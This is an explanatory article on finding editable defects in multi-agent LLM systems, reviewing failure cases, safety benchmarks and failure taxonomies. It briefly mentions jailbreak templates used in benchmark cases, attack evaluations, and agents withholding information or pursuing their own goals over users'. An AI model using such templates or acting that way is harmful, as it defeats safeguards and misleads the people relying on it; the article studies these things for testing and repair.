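# Detecting specific functional defects in multi-agent LLM systems

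## Multi-agent systems, failures and defects

A multi-agent LLM system is a program in which several agents built on large language models work on one task, each with its own role, instructions and tools. Developers use them to write software, research companies, produce videos and handle customers' questions. They often fail, and the failures are hard to trace. One run may contain dozens of messages between agents, most of them fluent and plausible, and the cause of a failure may lie in a sentence of English, in a line of code, or outside the program. Detecting a defect means finding the part of the program that a developer should change.

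### Agents, tools and orchestrators

A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software around it turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) calls this software scaffolding. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge et al., 2026) calls it the harness, and puts the harness of OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, at over 196,000 lines of code. A tool is a function that the model can use through this software, such as a web search or a calculator. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, the software runs the tool, and the result joins the text that the model reads next.

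Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat*, a manual page for the AutoGen framework, gives an example of a team of three agents. Their task is to find the Miami Heat basketball player with the most points in the 2006–07 season and calculate the percentage change in his rebounds between the next two seasons. A planning agent splits the task into four subtasks. A web search agent, whose only tool is a search function, makes three searches. A data analyst agent, whose only tool computes percentage changes, calculates a change of 85.98 percent. The planning agent then writes the answer and the word TERMINATE, which ends the run.

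The orchestrator, which may be an agent or a plain rule, decides which agent acts next. In the basketball example, a language model reads the conversation so far, along with each agent's name and description, and picks the next speaker, meaning the agent that will produce the next message or tool call. The software sends that agent's message to all the others and checks whether a stopping condition holds, in this case the word TERMINATE or a total of 25 messages. If neither holds, the cycle repeats. An orchestrator can also manage the task itself. In one arrangement that Reid and colleagues describe, a central agent splits up the task, hands out the pieces and merges the results. The other agents generally do not see the whole task, so a bad split affects everything after it.

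A developer can fix the speaking order in advance, most simply as a rotation through a list, or let it be chosen during the run. AG2, another framework for such group conversations, offers rotation, random choice, choice by a human and choice by a model, and uses the last by default. A fixed order is easier to control, but an order chosen during the run adapts better when a task takes an unexpected turn. If the order is chosen during the run, the developer has to work out which orders are acceptable, because nobody has written them down.

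### Failure, mistake and defect

Software engineers have long distinguished faults from failures. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026), a study of 409 repaired bugs in five frameworks, follows this usage, with "fault" meaning a static defect in code or configuration and "failure" meaning incorrect behaviour that an outsider can observe. A third term is useful for agents, because an agent can take a wrong step that is neither a fault nor a failure.

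A failure occurs when a run observably departs from what the system should do. A mistake is a wrong step in one run, where a step is a single action by one agent (a message, a tool call or a decision). A defect is an editable part of the system that makes failures occur or recur, such as a prompt, a speaking-order rule, a tool description, a stopping condition or code. Unlike a mistake, a defect is present before the first run and remains until someone edits it.

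One bug that Zhang and colleagues collected includes a defect, a mistake and a failure. In the SmolAgents framework, a manager agent was supposed to hand tasks to other agents. Its prompt listed "request" as the only argument it could give them, but the correct name was "task". The defect was the wrong word in the prompt, the mistake was the manager's faulty attempt to delegate, and the failure was that the work never reached the team.

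*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 385 faults from 40 code repositories and recorded each fault's type, symptom and root cause separately. These three do not match up one to one. The paper found that faults in scheduling, delegation and stopping logic can make agents skip tasks, repeat actions, lose track of where they are or loop without end. Two failure reports that look unrelated may therefore stem from the same few lines of code.

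A single failure can also require several weaknesses. Reid and colleagues give an invented example from a manufacturer's supply chain. A forecasting agent misreads 10.5 thousand units on a bar chart as 105 thousand. The purchasing agent accepts the figure and places rush orders for ten times too much material. Either better chart reading or a check on implausible forecasts before any money was spent would have prevented this, so the failure cannot be traced to a single defect.

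### The ShortsMaker loop

ShortsMaker, an open-source program that makes short videos, is the opening example in *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an automated testing tool for multi-agent programs. The program has four agents. A script writer turns the user's description into a script, a voice actor and a graphic designer each work from the script, and a director assembles their output into a video.

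Once the sound and images exist, the director calls an outside service to generate the video, and must then end the run in a separate turn. This requires two turns in a row, which the program's communication setting does not allow any agent to take. After the director has made the video, the turn passes to another agent, the run does not end, and the system loops. If the agents took turns in rotation, the director would get another turn after the other three had spoken, but by then there might well be a new script and new images to deal with. This is a guess at why the run loops instead of finishing one round late.

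Someone reading the log of this run will notice the director first, because the video is ready and the director has not ended the run, which is its job. "The director, just after the video" is a fair answer to which agent and which step went wrong, but it is a poor guide to fixing the problem. The defect is in the setting, which doesn't give the director a second turn, so rewriting the director's prompt to insist that it take one and end the run would change nothing.

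In AutoGen, such a setting can be a single parameter. The selector team that Microsoft documents does not pick the same agent twice in a row by default unless no other is available, but the developer can lift this restriction by setting `allow_repeated_speaker` to true. An older AutoGen reference from Microsoft gives the opposite default, which lets any agent be picked twice in a row. A developer who moved a design from the old version to the new one could create this kind of loop without changing any prompts.

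A cap on the number of messages, like the 25 in the basketball example, would stop the loop without fixing its cause, and the failure would then look like a run that ended too late instead of one that never ended. The developer could repair the system by allowing repeated turns, letting the director make the video and close the run in a single turn, or adding a stopping condition that checks for the finished file. The setting is the natural thing to blame because it conflicts with what the director has to do, but calling it "the defect" is partly a judgement about which edit is sensible.

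### Rome and Milan

The ShortsMaker case is clear-cut because the rule applies in every run, but a second case from Hui and colleagues is harder to classify. An agent in a program that writes financial reports was explicitly instructed to analyse property listings in Rome but processed data for Milan. There was a failure, because the run departed from what the system should do, and a mistake, because the agent took a wrong step, but it is much less clear whether there was a defect.

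Hui and colleagues file the case under "Prompt and Instruction Deviation", a group that covers 15 of the 25 failures in which an agent did its own task wrongly. They list the group as a root cause, but the label only describes what the agent did, without identifying what to edit to fix it. Zhang and colleagues would probably classify the case differently. They distinguish bugs in a framework or in an application built on it from what they call task-level failures, in which the agent misses its goal although the code works as intended.

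Several things in a program could bias an agent towards Milan, though none has been established as the cause here. The prompt might contain a worked example about Milan, or the search tool might default to Milan when a field is empty. Microsoft notes that an AutoGen team keeps its conversation after a task is finished unless the program resets it, so an earlier request about Milan could also still be in the agent's context when the request about Rome arrives. In each case, editing the responsible part of the program should make the failure rarer.

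A failure can instead happen by chance. Language models usually choose their words by random sampling, so the same agent may respond differently or take a different action under identical conditions, as Reid and colleagues point out. A model that almost always reads "Rome" correctly will occasionally misread it, even when no particular sentence or line of code is at fault.

A rough test separates the two. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail with the program as it stands, and *p′* the share that fail after a change to one part. Calling that part a defect means claiming that *p′* is lower than *p* by more than chance would explain. In ShortsMaker, *p* should be close to 1 as long as the rule stands. For Milan, a single failed run gives very little evidence about *p* and none about *p′*. A few reruns are not enough either, because an agent that picks the wrong city in one run out of twenty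 will still get ten reruns in a row right about 60 percent of the time.

Hui and colleagues found their failures with a tool that varies the program while testing it. Among other changes, the tool can switch one agent to a different model or alter its temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. A failure that appears only under such a change may reflect the change more than the program its developer shipped.

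Even a purely random slip can expose a defect, though. If the report is going to a client, a developer could reasonably fix this by adding a step that compares the city in the request with the city in the analysis. Whether the missing check counts as a defect depends on how reliable the system was supposed to be, which nobody has written down for most of these programs. A single run is enough to call the Milan case a failure and a mistake, but not a defect.

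### Why ordinary software testing struggles

A conventional software test supplies an input, runs the program and compares the result with the expected one. Such tests can catch many problems in agent systems. Zhang and colleagues found that 52 percent of the framework bugs they studied came from general programming faults, and 54 percent showed up as crashes or error messages. The Rome and Milan case and the ShortsMaker loop are not bugs of this kind. Hui and colleagues give three reasons why tests miss such cases.

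The specification of what the agents should do is spread over prompts, agent descriptions, code comments and configuration files, mostly in informal English. Some of this text also works as program logic. In AutoGen's selector team, for example, an agent's one-line description helps determine when it gets a turn, so a vague description can send work to the wrong agent even if the code has no errors.

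The number of possible behaviors is another difficulty. ShortsMaker has one valid path through its agents if their order is fixed and two if it is free, since the voice actor and the graphic designer can swap places. Counting incorrect paths as well, three agents that may speak in any order for twenty turns can produce about 3.5 billion different sequences, even ignoring what the messages contain. Yet Hui and colleagues observe that developers tend to write one or two test cases for the main function.

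Larger projects test more, but still leave gaps in code whose behaviour depends on the model's output. Xiong and colleagues studied ten widely used agent systems and found that their tests ran an average of 44 percent of the lines in such code. The tests detected about a third of the small artificial faults the researchers planted there. Coverage was generally better where the possible values were few and explicit, as in checks on whether a tool call is permitted, and worse in the code that coordinates agents. It ranged from 5 percent of lines in one system to 93 percent in another, so low coverage is avoidable. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source projects and found that tests for failures across several tool calls remain rare.

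The last reason is that correctness depends on meaning. Every test needs a way to decide whether the run was correct, called a test oracle. For a sorting function, the oracle is a line of code. But a property report on Milan may be well formed, well written and complete, and only a reader who knows that the request was about Rome can tell that it is wrong. Of the 61 failures that Hui and colleagues report from 16 programs, only five were crashes. That proportion reflects the kinds of failure their tool targeted, but a test that only checks for error messages would still have missed the other 56.

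### Three levels of answer

Methods for studying these failures differ in what kind of answer they can return, and it is easy to take one kind for another.

Some methods measure a failure rate for the whole system, such as the percentage of runs that ShortsMaker fails to finish. This rate is enough to compare two versions or to decide against releasing one. Xiong and colleagues note that most agent benchmarks work at this level, because they score the finished task and treat the agent as a black box.

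Other methods locate the failure within a single run. For ShortsMaker, that would be the director's turn after the video, and for the property report, the step where Milan first appeared. Researchers call this failure attribution, and many of them look for the decisive error, roughly the mistake whose correction would have saved the run. This saves a developer from reading the whole log, but the result applies only to that run, and the agent identified may have been stuck because of a bad rule.

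A developer ultimately needs to know which part of the system to edit, such as the rule against consecutive turns. This is the hardest answer to establish, because it predicts that changing the part will stop the failure or make it rarer in future runs. For the Milan report, there may be no such part, and the only options may be to use a different model or add a check.

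## What risk benchmarks for agents measure, and why their estimates are coarse

A risk benchmark is a fixed set of test cases used to measure how often an agent or system behaves unsafely or fails. Hui and colleagues write that such benchmarks give only coarse estimates of potential risk and lack a way to find concrete defects. They mention this in passing, in the related-work section of a paper introducing their own testing tool, and cite Agent-SafetyBench, a large benchmark for single agents, and a review article on trust and security in multi-agent systems that proposes several scores. The criticism fits Agent-SafetyBench fairly well, for more reasons than Hui and colleagues give, but it fits the review badly because the review did not measure anything.

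### How Agent-SafetyBench works

*AGENT-SAFETYBENCH* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,000 test cases, 250 for each of eight risk categories. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied bugs in agent frameworks.) In six of the categories, the agent does damage through its tools: it leaks data, loses property, spreads misinformation, causes physical harm, breaks the law or disrupts a service. The seventh is harmful or vulnerable code, which an agent may write with or without tools. The eighth is harmful text that the model produces without tools.

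Each case has an instruction, the failure modes the researchers expected and, usually, a set of simulated tools with their starting data. In one case, a user asks for the current infection rate. One tool returns 50 percent, and a second tool, which checks sources, would show that this figure is wrong. An agent that passes on the figure without checking it fails the test. The researchers adapted 876 cases from earlier datasets and used language models to generate the other 1,124. At least one researcher reviewed each case by hand.

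During a test, the model receives the instruction and the tool descriptions, then calls one tool at a time and reads each result until it gives a final answer. A second model, which the researchers trained for this purpose, reads the record of the run and labels the run safe or unsafe. The safety score is the percentage of runs that it labels safe.

Of the 16 agents, Claude 3 Opus scored highest at 59.8 percent and Qwen2.5-7B lowest at 18.8 percent, with an average of 38.5 percent. These models all date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. They are still useful because the paper's detailed breakdown shows how much a total score leaves out.

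### What the total averages over

The total score gives every case the same weight, so it depends on the mix of cases the researchers chose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 100 percent on producing harmful text and 32.4 percent on spreading misinformation through tools. If a company used the model only to write and publish posts, the second figure would fit that use much better than the total of 59.4.

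Two agents can also reach the same total in opposite ways. GLM-4-9B is a small model and Llama 3.1 405B a very large one, and their totals differ by about one point. The breakdown from Zhang, Cui and colleagues shows how little they have in common:

| Share of runs judged safe (percent) | GLM-4-9B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 cases | 36.5 | 35.4 |
| Cases without tools | 44.3 | 79.6 |
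| Cases with tools | 34.6 | 24.0 |
| Harmful text produced without tools | 57.2 | 98.8 |
| Disruption of a service | 50.8 | 19.6 |
| Cases with necessary information missing | 45.5 | 6.6 |

The large model refuses harmful requests well, but when it lacks the information needed for a tool call, it almost always makes the call anyway. The small model is much worse at refusing harmful requests but better at holding off on a call when information is missing. Someone improving these agents would start with a different problem in each, but couldn't tell that from the total scores.

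The safety score also doesn't measure whether the agent was helpful, so an agent that refused most requests would pass many of the tests. The researchers marked each case by whether the task could be completed safely, and measured separately how helpful each agent was. On tasks with a safe solution, strong agents such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about as helpful as weak ones and behaved more safely, so refusals alone did not produce their higher scores. They helped much less on tasks with no safe solution, which is the correct behavior.

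### How far the failure modes go

Agent-SafetyBench does more than most benchmarks to explain its scores. Zhang, Cui and colleagues describe ten failure modes and score each agent on each one. On average, agents behaved safely in 63.3 percent of cases where the danger was a wrong parameter, but in only 18.1 percent of cases where necessary information was missing. The lowest average, 12.5 percent, was for cases where the tool had a known problem, such as an email tool described as adding offensive remarks to messages.

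These figures are based on labels given to the test cases, not to individual runs. The researchers labeled each case with the ways they expected an agent to go wrong, and one case can have several labels. The infection-rate case has two, for failing to call a necessary tool and for trusting a tool's result without validation. If an agent fails this case, both scores fall, even if the agent did something else unsafe that nobody anticipated. A score of 18.1 percent therefore shows that agents did badly on cases that share an expected problem, but not that this problem caused each failure.

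The paper infers "two fundamental safety defects" from the failure modes: a lack of robustness in using tools and a lack of risk awareness. Both are tendencies of a model rather than parts that a developer can edit. A developer who learns that an agent lacks risk awareness still has to choose whether to change its prompt, rewrite a tool description, add a check before dangerous actions or switch to another model.

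The researchers tried one of these repairs, a prompt that listed the ten failure modes and told the agent to avoid them. They also tried a longer version with detailed descriptions and examples. The prompts did not help weak models such as Qwen2.5-7B. They helped GPT-4o somewhat, which suggests that the list contains useful information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted safely in 59.4 percent of runs without the added prompts and in less than 70 percent even with the longer one, so more than 30 percent of its runs were still unsafe. If a missing warning had been the main defect, adding it should have removed most of the failures. The experiment rules out that explanation but doesn't identify the actual defect.

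### The TRiSM scores

The second work that Hui and colleagues cite is closer to their argument in subject because it is about multi-agent systems. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) reviews 180 studies of trust, risk and security management (TRiSM) in such systems and proposes two scores. The Component Synergy Score counts or weights the effective interactions between agents, and is higher when their actions complement each other. The Tool Utilization Efficacy score combines several measures of tool use, including whether an agent chooses the right tool and fills in the right parameters.

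The review defines both scores in words but gives no formula for either. To calculate the synergy score, a reader would have to decide what makes an interaction effective, how much each one should count, and whether to divide by the length of the run. Without that division, every useful exchange raises the score, so a team that needs forty messages could outscore a team that does the same work in ten. Yet the review elsewhere treats fewer messages as a sign of better coordination.

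Raza and colleagues do give formulas for two broader scores. One is for trustworthiness:

*T* = (*C* + *R* + *I*) / *S*

Here *C* is the accuracy of an agent's outputs, *R* its consistency over time, *I* its alignment with the user, and *S* the degree to which it pursues its own goals over the user's. The other combines trustworthiness, explainability, performance for the user and coordination into a weighted sum:

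*M* = *w*<sub>T</sub>*M*<sub>T</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>*M*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>U</sub>*M*<sub>U</sub> + *w*<sub>C</sub>*M*<sub>C</sub>

Each *M* on the right is a score on a common scale, and each *w* is a weight that depends on the application. With four equal weights of 0.25, a system that scores 0.75 on every measure gets the same composite score, 0.75, as a system that scores 1 on three measures and 0 on explainability. Similarly, if the efficacy score for tool use were a simple average, an agent that picks the right tool 90 percent of the time and the right parameters 50 percent of the time would score the same as one with those figures reversed. The first agent may need clearer descriptions of the parameters, while the second may need clearer descriptions of what each tool is for.

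The review itself warns that a single number can hide specific weaknesses, and recommends publishing the score for each category alongside the composite. To that extent, Hui and colleagues repeat a criticism that Raza and colleagues had already made of this type of score.

There is little sign that anyone has used the two new scores. Raza and colleagues describe their article as a conceptual survey with no benchmark evaluations. They name ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems that organise agents into a software team, as practical places to try such measures, but report no results from either. The abstract of the published version of *TRiSM for Agentic AI* still presents the scores as proposals. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, a research survey from August 2026, credits TRiSM with introducing them, without naming any system that anyone has scored. TRiSM therefore has no estimates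 that could be called coarse, and Hui and colleagues are wrong to describe it as assessing real-world workflows with a coordination score.

### Evaluations under attack and for data leakage

Some evaluations, such as the TAMAS benchmark, test multi-agent systems directly, which makes them more relevant to someone who builds teams of agents than a test of one model. But TAMAS measures how these systems respond to attacks, and neither the ShortsMaker loop nor the report on Milan needed an attacker. Any rate of successful attacks is also an average over different attacks and tasks. A team that always fails against one kind of attack and resists the rest can have the same rate as a team that sometimes fails against every kind, although the first probably has one weak point and the second several.

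In 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea evaluated three agents for data leakage, using 12 tasks and five types of risk. An overall leakage rate from such a set would average over tasks, types of risk and perhaps agents. A separate rate for each type would be based on fewer than three tasks on average, unless some tasks cover several types. However, a person can read every run in a set this small.

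### Five agents in series

A single score for a whole team doesn't show how well each agent performs. Suppose five agents work in sequence, and a run succeeds only if all five do their parts correctly. If each agent independently succeeds 95 percent of the time, the team succeeds in 0.95⁵ ≈ 77.4 percent of runs.

In a second team, four of the agents never fail and the fifth succeeds 77.4 percent of the time, so the team also succeeds in 77.4 percent of runs. Each team would fail about 452 of 2,000 test cases, and the benchmark would rank them equal.

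The two teams need quite different repairs. In the second team, fixing one agent removes every failure. In the first, making one agent perfect only raises the success rate to 0.95⁴, or 81.5 percent, and the developer has to improve all five to get much further. A third team could get the same score with five perfect agents if a handover between two of them lost a file in 22.6 percent of runs. The benchmark gives only the product of the five agents' success rates, and an unlimited number of combinations have the same product.

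Testing each agent separately would distinguish the first team from the second. Such testing is difficult because each agent needs its own test oracle, and its test inputs have to resemble what the other agents would really send it. The third team would also pass all five tests, because its defect is between the agents.

A team's success rate cannot be calculated from its agents' scores alone, even if those scores are accurate. If each of five agents fails in 5 percent of runs, and the team fails whenever any agent does, the team's success rate can range from 75 percent, when no two agents fail in the same run, to 95 percent, when all five fail in exactly the same runs. The rate is 77.4 percent if the failures are independent, but independence is doubtful when the agents share a model and may fail on the same inputs.

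Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, argue more broadly that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection, because the agents' interactions can create failures that none of them shows alone. In their invented example, a purchasing agent ordered ten times too much material because the forecast it received was based on a misread chart. The agent would probably do well in a test by itself, since its order was sensible for that forecast. A benchmark of that agent would expose the problem only if its writers thought to include absurd forecasts from another trusted agent.

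Every case in Agent-SafetyBench contains a user, one agent and some tools, so none can fail because of a bad handover between agents or a speaking-order rule. Hui and colleagues do not mention this, although it supports their claim more strongly than the coarseness of the estimates does.

### Why more test cases would not locate the defect

The word "coarse" can suggest that a benchmark is too small, as though a larger one would give a finer picture. Size affects sampling error, which is how much a score would vary if the researchers drew another set of similar cases. For a score *p* on *n* independent cases, the usual 95 percent margin is about

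±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At a score of 60 percent, the margin of error is about ±2 points for 2,000 cases and about ±6 points for the 250 cases in one risk category. For a single pass over 12 tasks, it would be about ±28 points, which is too wide to tell most agents apart.

Agent-SafetyBench's margins of error are probably somewhat wider than the formula implies, because its cases are not fully independent. For example, Zhang, Cui and colleagues made 200 of them by combining 50 harmful questions with 20 templates designed to get past a model's refusals. A model that resists one template tends to pass all the cases that use it, so these 200 cases provide less information than 200 unrelated ones.

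Quadrupling the benchmark to 8,000 cases would cut the margin of error on the overall success rate to about ±1 point, but it would not help distinguish the two teams of five agents. Even a million runs would only show more precisely that both teams succeed 77.4 percent of the time, without revealing which one has a single weak agent. The benchmark loses that information when it adds up its results, so the remedy is to keep more information from each run. Collecting more runs helps only if someone also breaks them down, since small groups of cases need larger totals to give usable figures.

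### Judges, simulations and a shared prompt

Adding cases to a benchmark does not remove other sources of error, such as mistakes in scoring. The model that scored Agent-SafetyBench mislabelled about one run in twelve when compared with human labels on 200 test records. Its 91.5 percent agreement was still well above the 75.5 percent that GPT-4o reached on the same task without special training.

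If the scorer's mistakes are equally likely for safe and unsafe runs, they move every score closer to 50 percent. The observed score is then 8.5 points plus 0.83 times the true score, so Claude 3 Opus's 59.8 percent would correspond to a true score of about 62 percent, and Qwen2.5-7B's 18.8 percent to about 12 percent. If the mistakes are all in the same direction, a score can be off by as much as 8.5 points, four times the sampling margin. The error may also differ between agents, because all the scorer's training records came from just two of the sixteen models compared, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers measured its accuracy on a third, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

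Unlike most agent benchmarks, Agent-SafetyBench judges an agent's tool calls as well as its final answer. Its scorer produces an analysis and a verdict for each run, but the score uses only the verdict, so a run that went wrong counts the same regardless of which tool call it went wrong at.

The simulated environments also limit what the benchmark can detect. The researchers wrote each one as a small Python program with tools that return prepared data. This makes tests safe and repeatable, and lets them test situations that would be hard to arrange, though some of these are unlikely, such as cloning minds or analysing brainwaves for authentication. A defect that depends on how a real service behaves, such as a slow response or an unexpected file format, can appear only if the simulation includes that behaviour.

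For finding defects, it matters most that the benchmark replaces the developer's own prompts with a standard one. The paper's 16 "agents" are 16 models with nearly identical instructions (some small models got stricter formatting rules). These instructions tell the agent to finish the task on its own and include the sentence "I won't talk with you again". In one of the benchmark's examples, the agent is asked to email John, but the contact list has two Johns. The agent emails both, which the scorer is supposed to mark as unsafe.

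A sensible assistant would ask which John the user meant, but the standard prompt discourages asking, and agents were safe in only 18.1 percent of the cases with missing information. The prompt probably caused some of these failures, and the same model would probably do better in a product that encourages its agent to ask questions. It might do worse in a product whose prompt pushes the agent even harder to finish. The score doesn't show which, because the test didn't include the developer's prompt. It also didn't include the developer's tool descriptions, stopping conditions or speaking order, which are where an editable defect would be, so ShortsMaker would loop even if every model in it had a perfect score.

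### What a coarse estimate is good for

These benchmarks were not designed mainly to find defects, and a coarse estimate is arguably enough for some decisions. A company choosing between two models needs a fair comparison on the same cases, not an explanation of why one leaks data more often. Agent-SafetyBench can support this comparison when the difference is large. The 41-point gap between its first and last models is far larger than any plausible error. The 0.4-point gap between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is well within the margin of error, which is about ±3 points for a difference between two scores near 60 percent if their errors are independent.

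The same goes for release decisions. If an agent behaves unsafely in 40 percent of a reasonable set of tests, its developer should hold it back without waiting for an explanation of the failures. A test suite that described five specific defects would be less useful here, because it wouldn't show how often users would run into them or how many others remain.

A benchmark can also help with repair once someone suspects a particular part of the program, because its fixed set of cases makes it convenient to measure the failure rate before and after changing that part. The experiment with defence prompts made this kind of comparison. With 2,000 cases, a rise from 60 to 65 percent would be clear, but a rise from 60 to 61 would not. The result applies to the developer's system only if the cases are run on that system.

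Category breakdowns do narrow the search for defects, and Hui and colleagues pass over this too quickly in their dismissal. On average, the agents in Agent-SafetyBench behaved safely in 15.6 percent of the cases on spreading misinformation. Zhang, Cui and colleagues attribute this to agents publishing material through posts, blogs and emails without validating it. A developer whose agent has a publishing tool can therefore start by inspecting whether the agent has any means of checking a claim and whether anything makes it use them.

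A breakdown of scores narrows the search more when its categories match the parts of the system. Suppose the weak agent in the second team of five is a calculator used in only half of the tasks. For the total to remain 77.4 percent, it must succeed on 54.8 percent of the tasks it handles. If the benchmark reports tasks with and without calculations separately, the scores are 54.8 and 100 percent, and the developer knows to check the calculator. If it sorts the same tasks by customer or by type of harm, each group will contain both kinds of task, and the scores may all be close to 77 percent. Agent-SafetyBench sorts its cases by type of harm, so in a system where three agents can send email, a poor score for leaking data could come from any of the three or from the rule that decides what each of them can read.

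## Failures sorted into types by reading logs

Agent-SafetyBench assigned categories to its test cases before any agent had run. Other researchers run existing systems on ordinary tasks, read the logs and sort the failures into types. The best-known list of this kind is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) developed it from runs of popular open-source systems.

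### Where the MAST categories came from

Six annotators read 150 traces from five systems, without a preset list of failure types. ChatDev and MetaGPT write software, HyperAgent repairs existing code, AppWorld operates simulated phone apps, and AG2 was used here to solve mathematics problems. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines of text each. The annotators noted each thing that went wrong, compared it with their earlier notes, and merged or split types until further traces produced no new ones.

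Three annotators then labelled the same traces independently, discussed where they differed and rewrote the definitions, and did this over several rounds. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of matching labels and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.88, which is high. They had spent hours settling the definitions together, so a developer using the list for the first time would probably agree with them less often.

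The final dataset that accompanies *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* is much larger, with more than 1,600 traces from seven systems. The two additions, Magentic-One and OpenManus, are general-purpose teams. The underlying models come from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families. Cemri and colleagues give these frequencies for the 14 failure modes:

| Group | Failure mode | Share of labelled failures (percent) |
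|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8 |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5 |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7 |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8 |
| | Being unaware of the stopping condition | 12.4 |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2 |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8 |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4 |
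| | Withholding information | 0.85 |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9 |
| | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2 |
| Task verification (23.5) | Stopping too early | 6.2 |
| | Checking the result incompletely or not at all | 8.2 |
| | Checking the result wrongly | 9.1 |

These percentages are shares of all labelled failures, not of runs, and one run can have several labels. Repetition, for instance, makes up 15.7 percent of the labels but may occur in a considerably larger share of runs.

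The group names suggest where to make a repair, but Cemri and colleagues assigned each failure mode to a fixed group for all runs. A repeated step therefore counts as a design issue even when the design was fine and the model repeated itself. An earlier version of the paper called this group "specification issues", which would have led a developer to check the prompts first. The ShortsMaker loop would probably be labeled as unawareness of the stopping condition, although the director may have correctly determined that the run should end but had no turn in which to end it.

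Withheld information is the rarest mode, which is surprising for teams whose members depend on one another's messages. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026) sorts a much larger collection of 3,211 failed runs and also lists poor information sharing among its rarest labels. Agents may really share what they know, but both counts are probably too low, because an unsent message leaves no line in the log and a reader can notice its absence only by keeping track of what each agent knew.

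### The model that did most of the labelling

People cannot read 1,600 traces of this length, so Cemri and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o1, to label them. Its prompt contained definitions of the failure modes and some labelled examples. The model matched the human labels in 94 percent of its decisions about whether a particular mode occurred in a particular trace. It found 77 percent of the failures that people had marked, and people agreed with 83 percent of the ones it reported. Kappa was 0.77 with the examples in the prompt and 0.58 without them.

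The other figures imply that people marked only about 16 percent of the possible labels, or slightly more than two of the 14 modes per trace. An annotator that answered "no" every time would have been right about 84 percent of the time, which makes 94 percent less impressive. Kappa is the better measure, and at 0.77 the annotator is reliable enough to count the common modes.

It is not accurate enough for rare modes. The same figures imply false alarms in about 2.4 percent of all decisions. If those were spread evenly over the modes, each mode would be reported by mistake in 2.4 percent of traces. Withheld information made up 0.85 percent of labels, and at roughly two labels per trace, it would have been reported in only about 2 percent of traces in total. The real false alarms cannot be spread that evenly, but a developer still cannot draw conclusions from the difference between a mode at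 0.85 percent of labels and one at 1.9 percent.

In some newer work, models also create the categories. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) had three models explain, in their own words, why each marked passage was an error. The researchers condensed the explanations into 4,631 short descriptions and had models derive the error types from those. This method scales well, but the types may partly reflect how language models tend to describe mistakes.

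### Every error, or only the one that spreads

MAST records which failure modes occur in a run. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) instead marks each error where it occurred. Its 148 traces consist of spans, each recording one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Four annotators with software debugging experience went through the spans in order and noted each error's type, evidence and impact. They found 841 errors, an average of about 5.7 per trace.

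About four fifths of the traces come from a small multi-agent system in which a manager agent sends a search agent to answer questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Both agents ran on o3-mini. The other traces come from a single agent that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and fixed bugs in code, so they cannot contain a failure between agents.

Two types, badly formatted output and failure to follow instructions, account for 353 of the 841 errors, or 42 percent. Many of these do little damage. In one trace, the agent printed the first 20 characters of a directory listing instead of the first 20 entries, and the annotator rated the impact as low. In another, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it would call the search agent, but its code only printed the task. The search therefore never took place, and the impact was high.

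Deshpande and colleagues label that last error "tool selection". In MAST it would most naturally count as an action that contradicts the agent's stated reasoning, a type of misalignment between agents. Both labels are reasonable, but a developer given the first might rewrite the tool descriptions, while one given the second might look at how the agents talk to each other. Neither may think to check the code interpreter, which accepted a print statement as if it were a useful action.

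Deshpande and colleagues measured TRAIL's reliability by having reviewers check the labels on 63 traces. The reviewers changed about 5.5 percent of the spans, which the researchers call high agreement. This is a weaker test than the one for MAST, because the reviewers corrected existing labels instead of labelling independently. It is also easy to agree about spans that contain no error, which make up 71 percent of the dataset. If the reviewed traces were typical, the number of changed spans was nearly a fifth of the number of spans with errors.

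Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, look specifically for the root mistake that sets off later ones. Their dataset, AgentErrorBench, has 200 failed runs: 100 from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and 50 each from GAIA and the simulated shop WebShop. The conference version, *AgentDebug*, sorts mistakes by the module in which they arise: memory, reflection, planning, action, or the surrounding system, such as step limits and broken tools. Developers can often edit these modules separately, so the labels correspond more closely to parts of the program than MAST's do. However, the modules belong to a single agent, and the scheme has no obvious category for a bad handover between two agents.

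*Aegis* (2025) instead labelled each of 142 failed runs by its first failed subtask, ignoring mistakes that the agent corrected and that did not affect the outcome.

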